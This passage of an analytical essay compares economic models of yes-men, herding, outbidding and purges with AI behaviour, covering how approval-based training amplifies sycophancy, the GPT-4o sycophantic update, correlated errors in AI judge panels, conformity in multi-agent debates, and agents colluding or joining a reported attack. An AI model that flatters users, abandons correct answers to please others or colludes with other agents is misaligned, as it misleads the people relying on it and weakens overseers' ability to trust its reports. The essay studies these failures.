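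If the leader stops rewarding deputies for their relative standing and instead rewards each one for being close to her own figure, they become yes-men and the escalation stops at once. They are no more honest than before, but none of them gains by exceeding her figure.

The target levels off if the deputies have to pay part of the cost of past rises. It stops at 30 if they pay 100 euros for each point of those rises, and at 15 if they pay 400 euros.

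Checks against outcomes slow escalation gradually, so an office that catches the occasional exaggerator may still be in a runaway. Suppose a deputy loses 5,000 euros for each point by which a check finds that he has exaggerated. If the head checks one case in five, another point is worth 1,000 euros to him, compared with 2,000 without checks. The target then climbs by 2.5 points a year, which is slower but still has no limit. The gain from exaggerating disappears only when she checks two cases in five.

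A legal maximum of 25 stops the climb after three years, with all the deputies at 25. In the dollar auction, a budget discourages bidders before they reach it, but the legal maximum doesn't do this to the deputies, because each year's vacancy is a new contest and the winner of the first has already left. The deputies still want to stand out, so they may look for another way to outdo each other.

The climb also depends on how much the head learns from the slanted figures. Suppose her original study showed 10, and each time she sets her target she moves only part of the way from 10 toward the deputies' figure, which is always 5 points above her latest target. If she moves halfway, her target settles at 15. If she moves nine tenths of the way, it settles at 55. It rises without limit only if she gives her own study no weight. Her trust in her staff plays the role of b in the response test.

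Dismissals are the one condition that the climb doesn't need. Without them it continues at 5 points a year, because the deputies who stay have the same motives as those who left. If candidates' sincere views range from 0 to 20 and the head always dismisses the mildest, selection by itself moves the average toward 20 but never past it. But selection makes the result harder to undo, since sincere believers don't change their figures when the head changes the rewards.

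### The nine cases compared

The next table shows which of these conditions appear in each of the nine families of models. "Yes" means the condition is part of the basic model, and "some" means it appears only in certain versions.

| Case | Relative reward | Others bear the cost | Truth stays hidden | No fixed maximum | Superior absorbs the slant | Selection | Does distortion have a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
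| Yes-men | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some | No | Yes, the superior's own view |
| Reputation | Some | Yes | Some | Some | No | No | Yes, the expected answer or the cost of exaggerating |
| Herding | No | Some | Some | No | Some | No | Yes, the options on the agenda |
| Promotion contests | Yes | Some | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, the fixed prize and rising cost |
| Growth contests | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Some | Not if officials borrow to grow, until credit runs out |
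| Ethnic outbidding | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Some | Yes, the median voter, as long as voters' views stay put |
| Public conformity | No | Some | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, the size of the group and the content of the rule |
| Loyalty displays and purges | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Yes | Effort has one (the value of the post), but praise doesn't if it keeps getting easier |
| Loyal or biased staff | No | Yes | Some | No | No | Yes | Yes, the candidates available |

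Most published models of pandering don't produce Mommsen's cumulative radicalisation, because their subordinates distort up to some point and stay there. The two clear exceptions in the table add a yearly change to a basic contest. The borrowing official works from a base that rises every year, while praise becomes easier for the flatterer to give.

Meeting many of the favourable conditions is not enough for runaway escalation either. Ethnic parties meet or partly meet all six, yet two of them competing for the same voters stop at the median. Runaway escalation requires a motive to go beyond some reference point, and the reference point must then move in the same direction. Yes-men lack the motive, and so do clerks who enforce an unpopular rule only to avoid suspicion. Rivals for promotion have it, but in the basic contest their reference point does not move.

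Two models that don't escalate without limit on their own can do so when combined. In one, a loyal politician who has to prove that he won't sell out sets a policy of almost 7 when his voters want 6. In the other, voters come to want the policy they have lived with. In the combined model, the next loyal politician therefore faces voters who want about 7 and sets a policy of about 8, or more if the suspected traitors' aims haven't moved.

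Other combinations of conditions don't lead to escalation. If a ruler rewards agreement and also purges everyone who disagrees, her remaining staff all say 6 when she thinks 6. Her confidence rises each year, but nobody has a reason to say 5 or 7.

### A formal combination

Egorov and Sonin model repression and the choice of loyal aides together, and describe them as reinforcing each other. The more effective repression is, the less able the aides are, except in the equilibrium where nobody represses. But a ruler's reputation can get worse only once, so the aides' ability cannot fall below a certain level.

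The process can also reverse. If a ruler with a record of executions dies naturally, her successor and the next challenger may both have clean records, and the new ruler can again risk appointing a competent aide. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect some autocracies to be repressive and incompetent only from time to time. They mention Francisco Franco, who appointed competent reformers in the late 1950s after a steep fall in repression. A council slows the decline, because two aides have to betray the ruler together and each needs a larger bribe, so she can employ more competent people. Even with a council, she chooses less competent aides when the stakes are higher.

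Even so, the model lacks the rivalry that Kershaw described. Its aides decide whether to tell the ruler the truth, but they don't compete to propose harsher measures. A formal version of Kershaw's account would have to let several aides compete for the ruler's favour and let the ruler's wishes change in response to their proposals.

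## Language models trained on approval as yes-men

A chatbot is in much the same position as the deputies in the tax office, with the people who rate its answers in the role of the head. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and the raters often can't check the answers. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Researchers call such a model sycophantic if it gives less accurate answers to match a user's views or wishes.

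### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

Suppose a user writes that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, which they can't. Before its final training, a model will sometimes correct her and sometimes agree. Its developer then adjusts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and say which they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*).

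Raters can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developer builds a reward model, a second program that scores each answer to predict which ones they would choose. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the gap between two answers' scores sets how often raters are expected to choose one over the other. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 0.5 means they choose the higher-scoring answer 62 times out of 100.

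The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that score well, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens if this tuning works perfectly. If all agreeing answers earn one score and all corrections another, their result comes down to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

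Suppose the model agrees with the false claim 20 per cent of the time before tuning, or odds of 1 to 4. Raters prefer agreement 62 times out of 100, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5, and the penalty weight is 0.25. Tuning multiplies the odds by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 65 per cent of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate would have fallen to 3 per cent. The next table shows the results for other penalty weights.

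| Penalty weight | Model agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 99.98% |

A weaker penalty brings the rate closer to 100 per cent, where the model endorses the user's claim every time. But as long as raters reward only agreement, the model gets no extra reward for adding that astronauts can see her house too, so its distortion, like a yes-man's, goes no further than the superior's own view.

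### The rater as boss

The elements of training correspond to those of Prendergast's yes-men model roughly as follows.

| In the tax office | In training |
|---|---|
| What the deputy finds in the districts | What the model has learned about the subject from text |
| The head's own rough estimate | What the rater believes about the subject |
| The rumour about her view | The opinion that the user states or implies |
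| The bonus for being close to her figure | The score from the reward model |

The rumour has the loosest parallel in language model training. It tells the deputy what the person who pays him thinks, whereas the rater may not be the user and may not share her opinion. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement with the user anyway, either because they like answers that sound supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share her mistake.

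The second reason is Prendergast's mechanism, in which the evaluator checks a report against her own belief. This effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on the writers' own ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' ratings, though they don't test this. Using independent raters would be like hiding the head's view from the deputy.

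### When tuning makes agreement more common

Tuning amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, so whether it makes a language model more of a yes-man depends on whether agreeing answers score higher than corrections. Shapira and colleagues compared the two using publicly available reward models and factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

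They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and, as the theory predicts, rarer on the others.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can eliminate it. More choices from the same raters would not help, since the bias remains in Shapira and colleagues' analysis even with unlimited data. But their reward models favoured the correction on most questions, and on those questions the same kind of training works against sycophancy.

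Tuning does most harm on subjects the model was unsure about beforehand, just as a deputy who has only skimmed the files gives more weight to the rumour. With the reward gap and penalty weight from the first example, a model that agreed with a false claim 1 per cent of the time before tuning agrees 7 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that never agreed still never does.

Raters can also make a model sycophantic even if they dislike agreement on average. Suppose corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5, and the tenth, which gushes, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average −0.25. With a penalty weight of 2, tuning reduces agreement slightly, from 20 to 19.6 per cent. With a weight of 0.25, it raises agreement to 99 per cent, because the model now almost always gives gushing answers. A developer who tested only light tuning would miss this increase.

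Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. They subtract a fixed amount from the score of each answer that agrees with a false claim. In the Great Wall example, subtracting 0.5 cancels the raters' preference, and the model agrees 20 per cent of the time, as it did before tuning. The correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement. This is hard when a model agrees by leaving something out, and tuning may favour forms of agreement that the program misses.

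### Approval that misleads the learner

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, show how sycophancy can persist even when people approve of honesty more often than of agreement. Their learner wrongly assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honesty earns it with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose people approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of agreeing ones. A learner that always agrees gets approval 60 per cent of the time, estimates that honesty would get it only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always answers honestly gets approval 80 per cent of the time and stays honest. At these rates, a learner that starts out agreeing more than 75 per cent of the time ends up always agreeing. A learner with an accurate model of people's preferences would choose honesty wherever it started.

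If people rarely approve of either the honest answer or the agreeing one, the learner always rates the answer it isn't giving as better, so it keeps switching between them. It is certain to settle on honesty only if people approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

This trap depends on how the developer collects approval. When raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correction, the two rates add up to 100 per cent, so the learner's assumption is true. The trap can arise when people judge one answer at a time, for example with a thumbs-up button, because they can then approve of both.

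Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on six families of language models. In each run, a model answered 50 questions that contained a factual error and could see which of its last ten answers had earned approval. The models were reliably honest only in the theory's safe region. Where honest answers and answers that agreed with the error both usually earned approval, some runs got stuck agreeing. Where both rarely did, the models often switched between them.

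These results are weaker evidence about training than they may seem, because the experimenters put the feedback into the prompt and never changed the models themselves. A simple rule of repeating whatever has just earned approval, and otherwise switching, would also produce frequent switching when approval is rare and less when it is common, without any mistaken theory of what people want.

### The GPT-4o update

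The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

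OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The person who states an opinion therefore also scores the answer, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. The case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, since the ratings may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that OpenAI had also changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

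Fortune also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI wanted the truth but got agreement, as does the firm in Prendergast's model.

Short-term feedback has the same problem as evaluating a deputy before anyone knows whether his advice was good. A user who asks whether to leave her job tonight may approve of an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as less regret and progress toward the user's goals. They recognise that these outcomes are hard to train on because they arrive late and can't easily be traced to a particular answer, while approval is immediate and plentiful.

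### How much models agree

Early evidence on raters comes from a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and co-authors. According to *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), the paper's roughly 15,000 comparisons showed that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 per cent. If that means raters choose the agreeing answer 56 times out of 100 instead of 50, the tuning in the Great Wall example would double the rate of agreement, from 20 to 40 per cent.

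Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert endorsing a wrong option. GPT-4, released in 2023, adopted the expert's answer 80 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72 to 18 per cent. GPT-5, released in 2025, adopted the expert's answer only 4 per cent of the time. Within the same family, larger models were also harder to mislead, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with size.

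Some of GPT-4's switching may not have been pandering. Suppose a model is 72 per cent sure of one of four options, and a doctor who is right nine times in ten names another. If the doctor's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the doctor's choice is about 74 per cent likely to be right, and an honest adviser would switch. Celebi and colleagues cite a study in which models changed their answers under pressure in about 58 per cent of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

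Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to exclude such deference. They chose claims about which users are unlikely to know anything a model doesn't, and removed prompts that supplied new evidence. For each of 349 claims they wrote 32 prompts, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and measured how much the support in a model's answer moved with the user's apparent belief. A score of 0 means the support didn't move with the belief at all, and a score of 100 means it moved by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

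In conversation, the leading models of August 2026 scored from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a model with a score of 28 gives a claim even odds when the user is undecided, it will sound about 60 per cent sure when the user seems 80 per cent sure. All the models pandered more when the user gave them a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a savings plan that assumes house prices never fall. On such tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70.

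Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, so these scores don't reflect harmless obedience. The scores depend on the prompts, though. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one program than on prompts written by another, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Newer models resist a blunt false claim better than GPT-4 did, but that doesn't show how well they question a false assumption inside a request.

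Even moderate pandering can have a large effect over a long conversation. Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of a claim on which the model has no view. If the model's score is 28 and she treats each answer as independent evidence, she will be more than 99 per cent sure after ten answers. She makes the same mistake as the head who takes subordinates' echoes for findings. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who developed delusions over days of conversation while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretations, but such reports can't show how often this happens.

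### Flattery or a trained habit

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* uses "sycophancy" for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which makes the model sound like an ambitious deputy. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, object that people flatter deliberately, to gain something, while a model's agreement comes from its training data and what its developers optimise for. The deputy who says 14 expects a bonus, but a trained model normally gains nothing by agreeing with a user. It is more like a deputy the head hired because he had agreed with all his previous bosses, and who would keep agreeing on a flat salary.

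This objection applies only partly to the yes-men model, which doesn't need the subordinate to have intentions. During training, the developer's software does the optimising that the deputy does in his head, and the result depends similarly on a reward and a cost. The model may therefore predict how a given set of raters will change a chatbot, even if it misdescribes what the chatbot does in later conversations.

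Sycophancy means trying to please somebody, but Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. A model that changes a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may just be unreliable. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that leave out human perception. Celebi and colleagues describe a set of experiments that did include people, with 1,604 participants. Sycophantic answers made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair relationships, yet users trusted the sycophantic assistants more and were more satisfied with them. These findings explain why raters reward agreement, but they don't show whether the model is aiming at their approval.

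Du and colleagues list differences between human and AI sycophancy, including hierarchy, initiative and audience. These suggest tests on which the two views disagree.

| Situation | A strategic flatterer | A trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will rate the answer | Stops agreeing | Keeps agreeing |
| The user has power over the model's future | Agrees more than with others | Agrees as much as with anyone |
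| The user hasn't stated an opinion | Tries to guess it | Has nothing to agree with |
| A well-informed third person is reading | Holds back | Doesn't change |

Du and colleagues argue that current models mostly wait for the user to reveal an opinion, which suggests habit rather than an attempt to guess the user's views. Some researchers test for guessing by adding a description of the user, such as her age and occupation, and checking whether the answers shift toward what such a person might think. Batzner and colleagues warn that this may confuse sycophancy with personalisation, since a good adviser also gives a student and a surgeon different answers.

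The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some support to the strategic view, because their models changed how often they agreed when the approval rates changed, without further training. But those models could see which of their recent answers had earned approval. A model could respond to approval in the experiment and still agree with users out of habit in ordinary conversations, which contain no such record.

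## Groups of AI agents tested against the models' assumptions

A single chatbot resembles Prendergast's yes-man because people who can't check its answers reward it for agreeing. Many AI systems now combine several agents, which are language models that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. Suppose the head of the tax office replaces her deputies with ten such agents. A manager agent collects their proposals for next year's target and gives her one figure. Whether the group panders, herds or escalates depends on which of the economists' assumptions still hold.

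### Careers, effort and punishment

The reputation models assume that a subordinate has a career to protect. An AI agent usually has none, because it starts each task without a record of the last one and nobody promotes it. A developer could create something like a career by letting agents keep the ratings of their past work. Those ratings would probably affect the agents' behavior, since the AI models in Xu and colleagues' experiment responded to visible approval.

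The assumption that subordinates bear the burden of their own effort also fails for AI agents. A deputy who skims the files saves his own time, but when an agent reads them all, its owner pays for the computing time. The head can therefore make her agents study more by buying more computing time, without the bonus that creates yes-men in Prendergast's model. However, the agents' developer has already trained them on approval, so they may already have the habit of agreeing that the bonus would have created.

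*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares the reward model that scores a chatbot's answers with Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu argues that training can likewise penalise answers that correct the user. The comparison fits the resulting behaviour better than the motive. The officials who agreed with Zhao could see a deer and lied out of terror. It is unknown whether AI agents feel anything like fear of punishment, but training changes what a language model tends to answer either way.

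Whether AI agents fit the models' assumptions matters because some researchers want to govern them as a state governs citizens. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring groups of agents while they work and steering them with prizes and sanctions. This requires agents to respond to sanctions. In Xu and colleagues' model of deception, an agent with mistaken beliefs about risk can keep deceiving however large the real penalty is.

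### Ten votes and one opinion

A manager who counts ten agents as ten advisers assumes that they make their mistakes independently. But the agents have often learned from similar texts and gone through similar training, so they may all be wrong about the same district. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, n agents carry the evidence of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 agents. A thousand would be worth 1.25.

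Suppose each agent's estimate of the right rise has a variance of 4, so it is typically wrong by 2 points. The average of ten independent estimates would typically be wrong by 0.6 points, but if the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically wrong by 1.8 points. A manager agent that treats the ten as independent therefore understates the typical error by a factor of about three when it reports the average to the head.

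Votes mislead in the same way. Suppose, as in the herding example, that the two rises are equally likely to be right and each agent is right 70 per cent of the time. If ten independent agents all said "steep", they would almost certainly be right. Now suppose that all ten give the same answer for the same reason in 80 per cent of cases and judge independently in the rest, so that their answers have a correlation of 0.8. When all ten agree, they are right about 70 per cent of the time, which is about as often as one agent alone.

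Measured correlations are lower than 0.8 but still high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. Their main panel combined five small models with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21 on average, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 92 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

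*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 independent judges on a test of language understanding. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, barely more than its best member. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

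The formal models' assumption of independent evidence mostly fails for AI agents, and using agents from several companies may only partly repair it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet the panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models alone, because the weaker models made more errors.

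### What agents know about their superior and one another

A human deputy has to learn the head's view from rumours, but an AI agent can often read it in its instructions. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people told an AI chatbot which way they were leaning on a decision and then discussed it. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. The assumption that subordinates know their superior's view therefore holds for agents whose instructions reveal it. But the head can hide her view from agents more easily than from people, because she can start a fresh copy of each agent with instructions that leave it out, and no colleague will pass it on.

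Agents in a group can also read one another's answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes a test modelled on Asch's conformity experiments, with one language model among six other agents. Llama3-70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time when all six others agreed, and 32.6 per cent when only three did. In one version of the test, Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of the six dissented. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that a pattern of conformity found in one model may not hold in another.

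*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) predicts a group's behaviour from a single agent's. Each agent in a simulated social network decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had done so. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. By measuring this response in one agent, the researchers could predict how far posts would spread and how many initial sharers it took to tip the network. Measuring this response is close to measuring b, the strength of response in the test for escalation.

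Who the peers are may matter as well as how many there are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) confirms that language models tend to conform to a majority of unnamed peers, then examines how group membership changes this. It mentions the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents exchanged messages on a shared board, so some may have imitated others. The number of participants doesn't establish that they did, because agents with similar training may make the same decision separately.

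### When copying helps and when it hurts

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may be conforming or learning. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had two or three agents debate questions with known answers for five rounds. They looked at debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, and counted how often the agents did not all end up right. For two copies of Llama 3.3 answering common-sense questions, the rate was 86 per cent. This figure overstates the harm because it includes debates in which the agents kept disagreeing.

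Agents that abandoned right answers more often scored higher for sycophancy (a correlation of 0.90). Another language model assigned those scores by reading the debates, so the two measures may partly capture the same thing. Yao and colleagues also prompted the debaters to be anything from "troublemakers" to "peacemakers". Pairs of peacemakers did worst, but the best pairs usually combined a peacemaker with a troublemaker. Debate sometimes improved accuracy. On a harder set of questions, three copies of Qwen3 were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for one copy.

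In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted how often discussion turned a right majority wrong and how often it corrected a wrong one. Three copies of the same model answered multiple-choice questions separately, then discussed them for three rounds. In 6,925 debates, a majority that began right ended wrong 253 times. Keeping the initial majority's answer every time would have prevented 251 of these failures but lost 804 cases in which discussion corrected a wrong majority.

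Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost a correct majority 8.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 2.2 per cent. Studies disagree on whether agents would do better to revise alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) favours isolated self-correction over unguided debate between copies of one model. But in Li and colleagues' tests of models that reason at length before answering, private revision produced fewer right answers than debate.

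These experiments support the herding models, because agents give up correct answers to agree with others. They give weaker support to Kuran's theory of hidden dissent. Researchers can record each agent's answer before it reads the others' answers, which is the private view that Kuran could never observe. But an agent that has switched may no longer hold that view, even though a fresh copy would state it again.

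*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) calls a cascade "runaway" if it doesn't correct itself, and argues that this depends on the strength of social influence relative to independent judgment. Such a cascade can leave a whole group on the wrong answer, but agents need some form of rivalry to be pushed beyond the available answers.

### Three places where rivalry can enter

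Competition can occur while a developer trains an agent, while agents work together, or in the market where developers compete for users. What wins differs in each case, and the agents themselves may not be competing at all.

During training, answers compete for the raters' preference in a rank-order tournament. Workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournament model limit their effort because each addition is more burdensome to them than the last, but answers exert no effort. Instead, the developer sets a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the competition can go.

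*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows what such a contest can reward. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages, and in one version also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

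The trained models usually won more often than their untrained versions, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. After training with the audience's comments, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of its social media contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama won more often too, but its social media disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

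The models' campaign statements became more populist when voters chose between them, as the theory of outbidding would suggest. But El and Zou trained each model only once. To test for escalation, they would have had to train it repeatedly against the latest winner, so that each round's statements had to outdo the previous round's false claims.

When a manager agent chooses among other agents' proposals, the choice alone can cause escalation. Suppose ten agents' proposals scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the manager always picks the highest because the head likes steep rises. The manager will pass on 13.1 on average, although no agent has tried to outbid another. If each year's proposals scatter around the previous year's target, the target reaches about 41 after ten years. Shared errors make the agents worse advisers but slow the escalation. If the proposals correlate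 at 0.8, they lie closer together, and the target reaches only about 24.

The closest experiment is a version of Yao and colleagues' debates where a judge agent chose between the debaters' answers. With two debaters, the judge chose a wrong answer less often than debaters without a judge failed to agree on the right one. Judges that echoed the debaters without much independent reasoning made more mistakes (a correlation of 0.64), but prompting a judge to be more agreeable hardly changed the group's accuracy. The experiment shows how a judge chooses, but it doesn't test how subordinates compete to be chosen, because the debaters had no prize to win.

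A prize might not make the agents compete, either. Pierucci and colleagues cite market simulations in which agents divided up the trade among themselves without being told to. Agents that collude could agree to report a figure that suits them all, and the head would again receive ten reports containing no more information than one.

AI developers compete for users' approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly argues that commercial incentives may make sycophancy a lasting trait of chatbots that act as friends or partners.

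Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such a race and found none. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024. Their 1,500 participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Developers may therefore have settled near the level that users like best, as two ethnic parties settle at the median voter.

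The disagreement may come from what people were asking about. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants needed information for decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may care more about hearing that she was right. Outbidding also becomes dangerous when the audience's own views shift, but neither chatbot in this experiment moved people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary one brought their choices closer together, and the more sycophantic one left them about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot.

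### Selection, checks and limits

Selection of survivors applies more fully to AI systems than to officials. A ruler can choose only from the available candidates, but a developer that keeps the version users like best builds the next versions from it, so each choice changes the range of candidates. If raters always preferred a little more agreement, selection alone could increase agreement without limit. The increase would stop if they preferred a moderate amount, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to.

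A manager agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it can't quickly find out whether a tax rise will cause a revolt. The models' assumption that the truth stays hidden therefore fails for much technical work but holds for much advice. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which would reveal shared mistakes before the manager counts votes. This helps only if the examples resemble the questions that nobody can check.

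Limits on what agents can do hold to the extent that developers enforce them. A developer decides which tools an agent can use, how long it runs and how much it may spend. The developer can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. These limits work like the tax office's legal maximum.

### How well each case fits

| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-men | Fits | Raters who can't check answers reward agreement, though study costs the agent nothing |
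| Reputation | Does not fit | An agent has no career unless a developer gives it a lasting record |
| Herding | Fits | Agents copy majorities, sometimes giving up correct answers |
| Promotion contests | Fits in part | Answers and proposals compete, but the agents bear no rising cost of their own |
| Growth contests | Fits in part | Training favours whatever the score counts, but agents aren't seeking a higher post |
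| Ethnic outbidding | Fits in part | Competing for audiences increased false claims, but there is no evidence of repeated rounds |
| Public conformity | Fits in part | Agents give way to majorities, but may not keep a private view to hide |
| Loyalty displays and purges | Does not fit | Praise costs a disloyal agent no more than a loyal one, and fear of removal is unproven |
| Loyal or biased staff | Fits in part | Developers keep the versions that people approve of, but not because they fear betrayal |

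The conclusions about reputation, loyalty and purges could change if developers gave agents lasting records and let superiors decide which agents continue. The debate experiments lasted three to five rounds, and their agents didn't learn from a superior's approval. The most important missing evidence is therefore about agent hierarchies that run for months, in which managers rate their subordinates' work and the ratings affect what the subordinates do next.

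Researchers could build a hierarchy like this and change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do with a government. They could run the same simulated tax office a hundred times with relative ratings and a hundred times with fixed standards. In each run they would record every agent's answer before it saw the others', and test whether each year's winning proposal became the next year's starting point. They would also need to compare what the lowest agents found with what the manager told the head. Niu warns that approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so a person at the top could lose control of decisions while still signing them.
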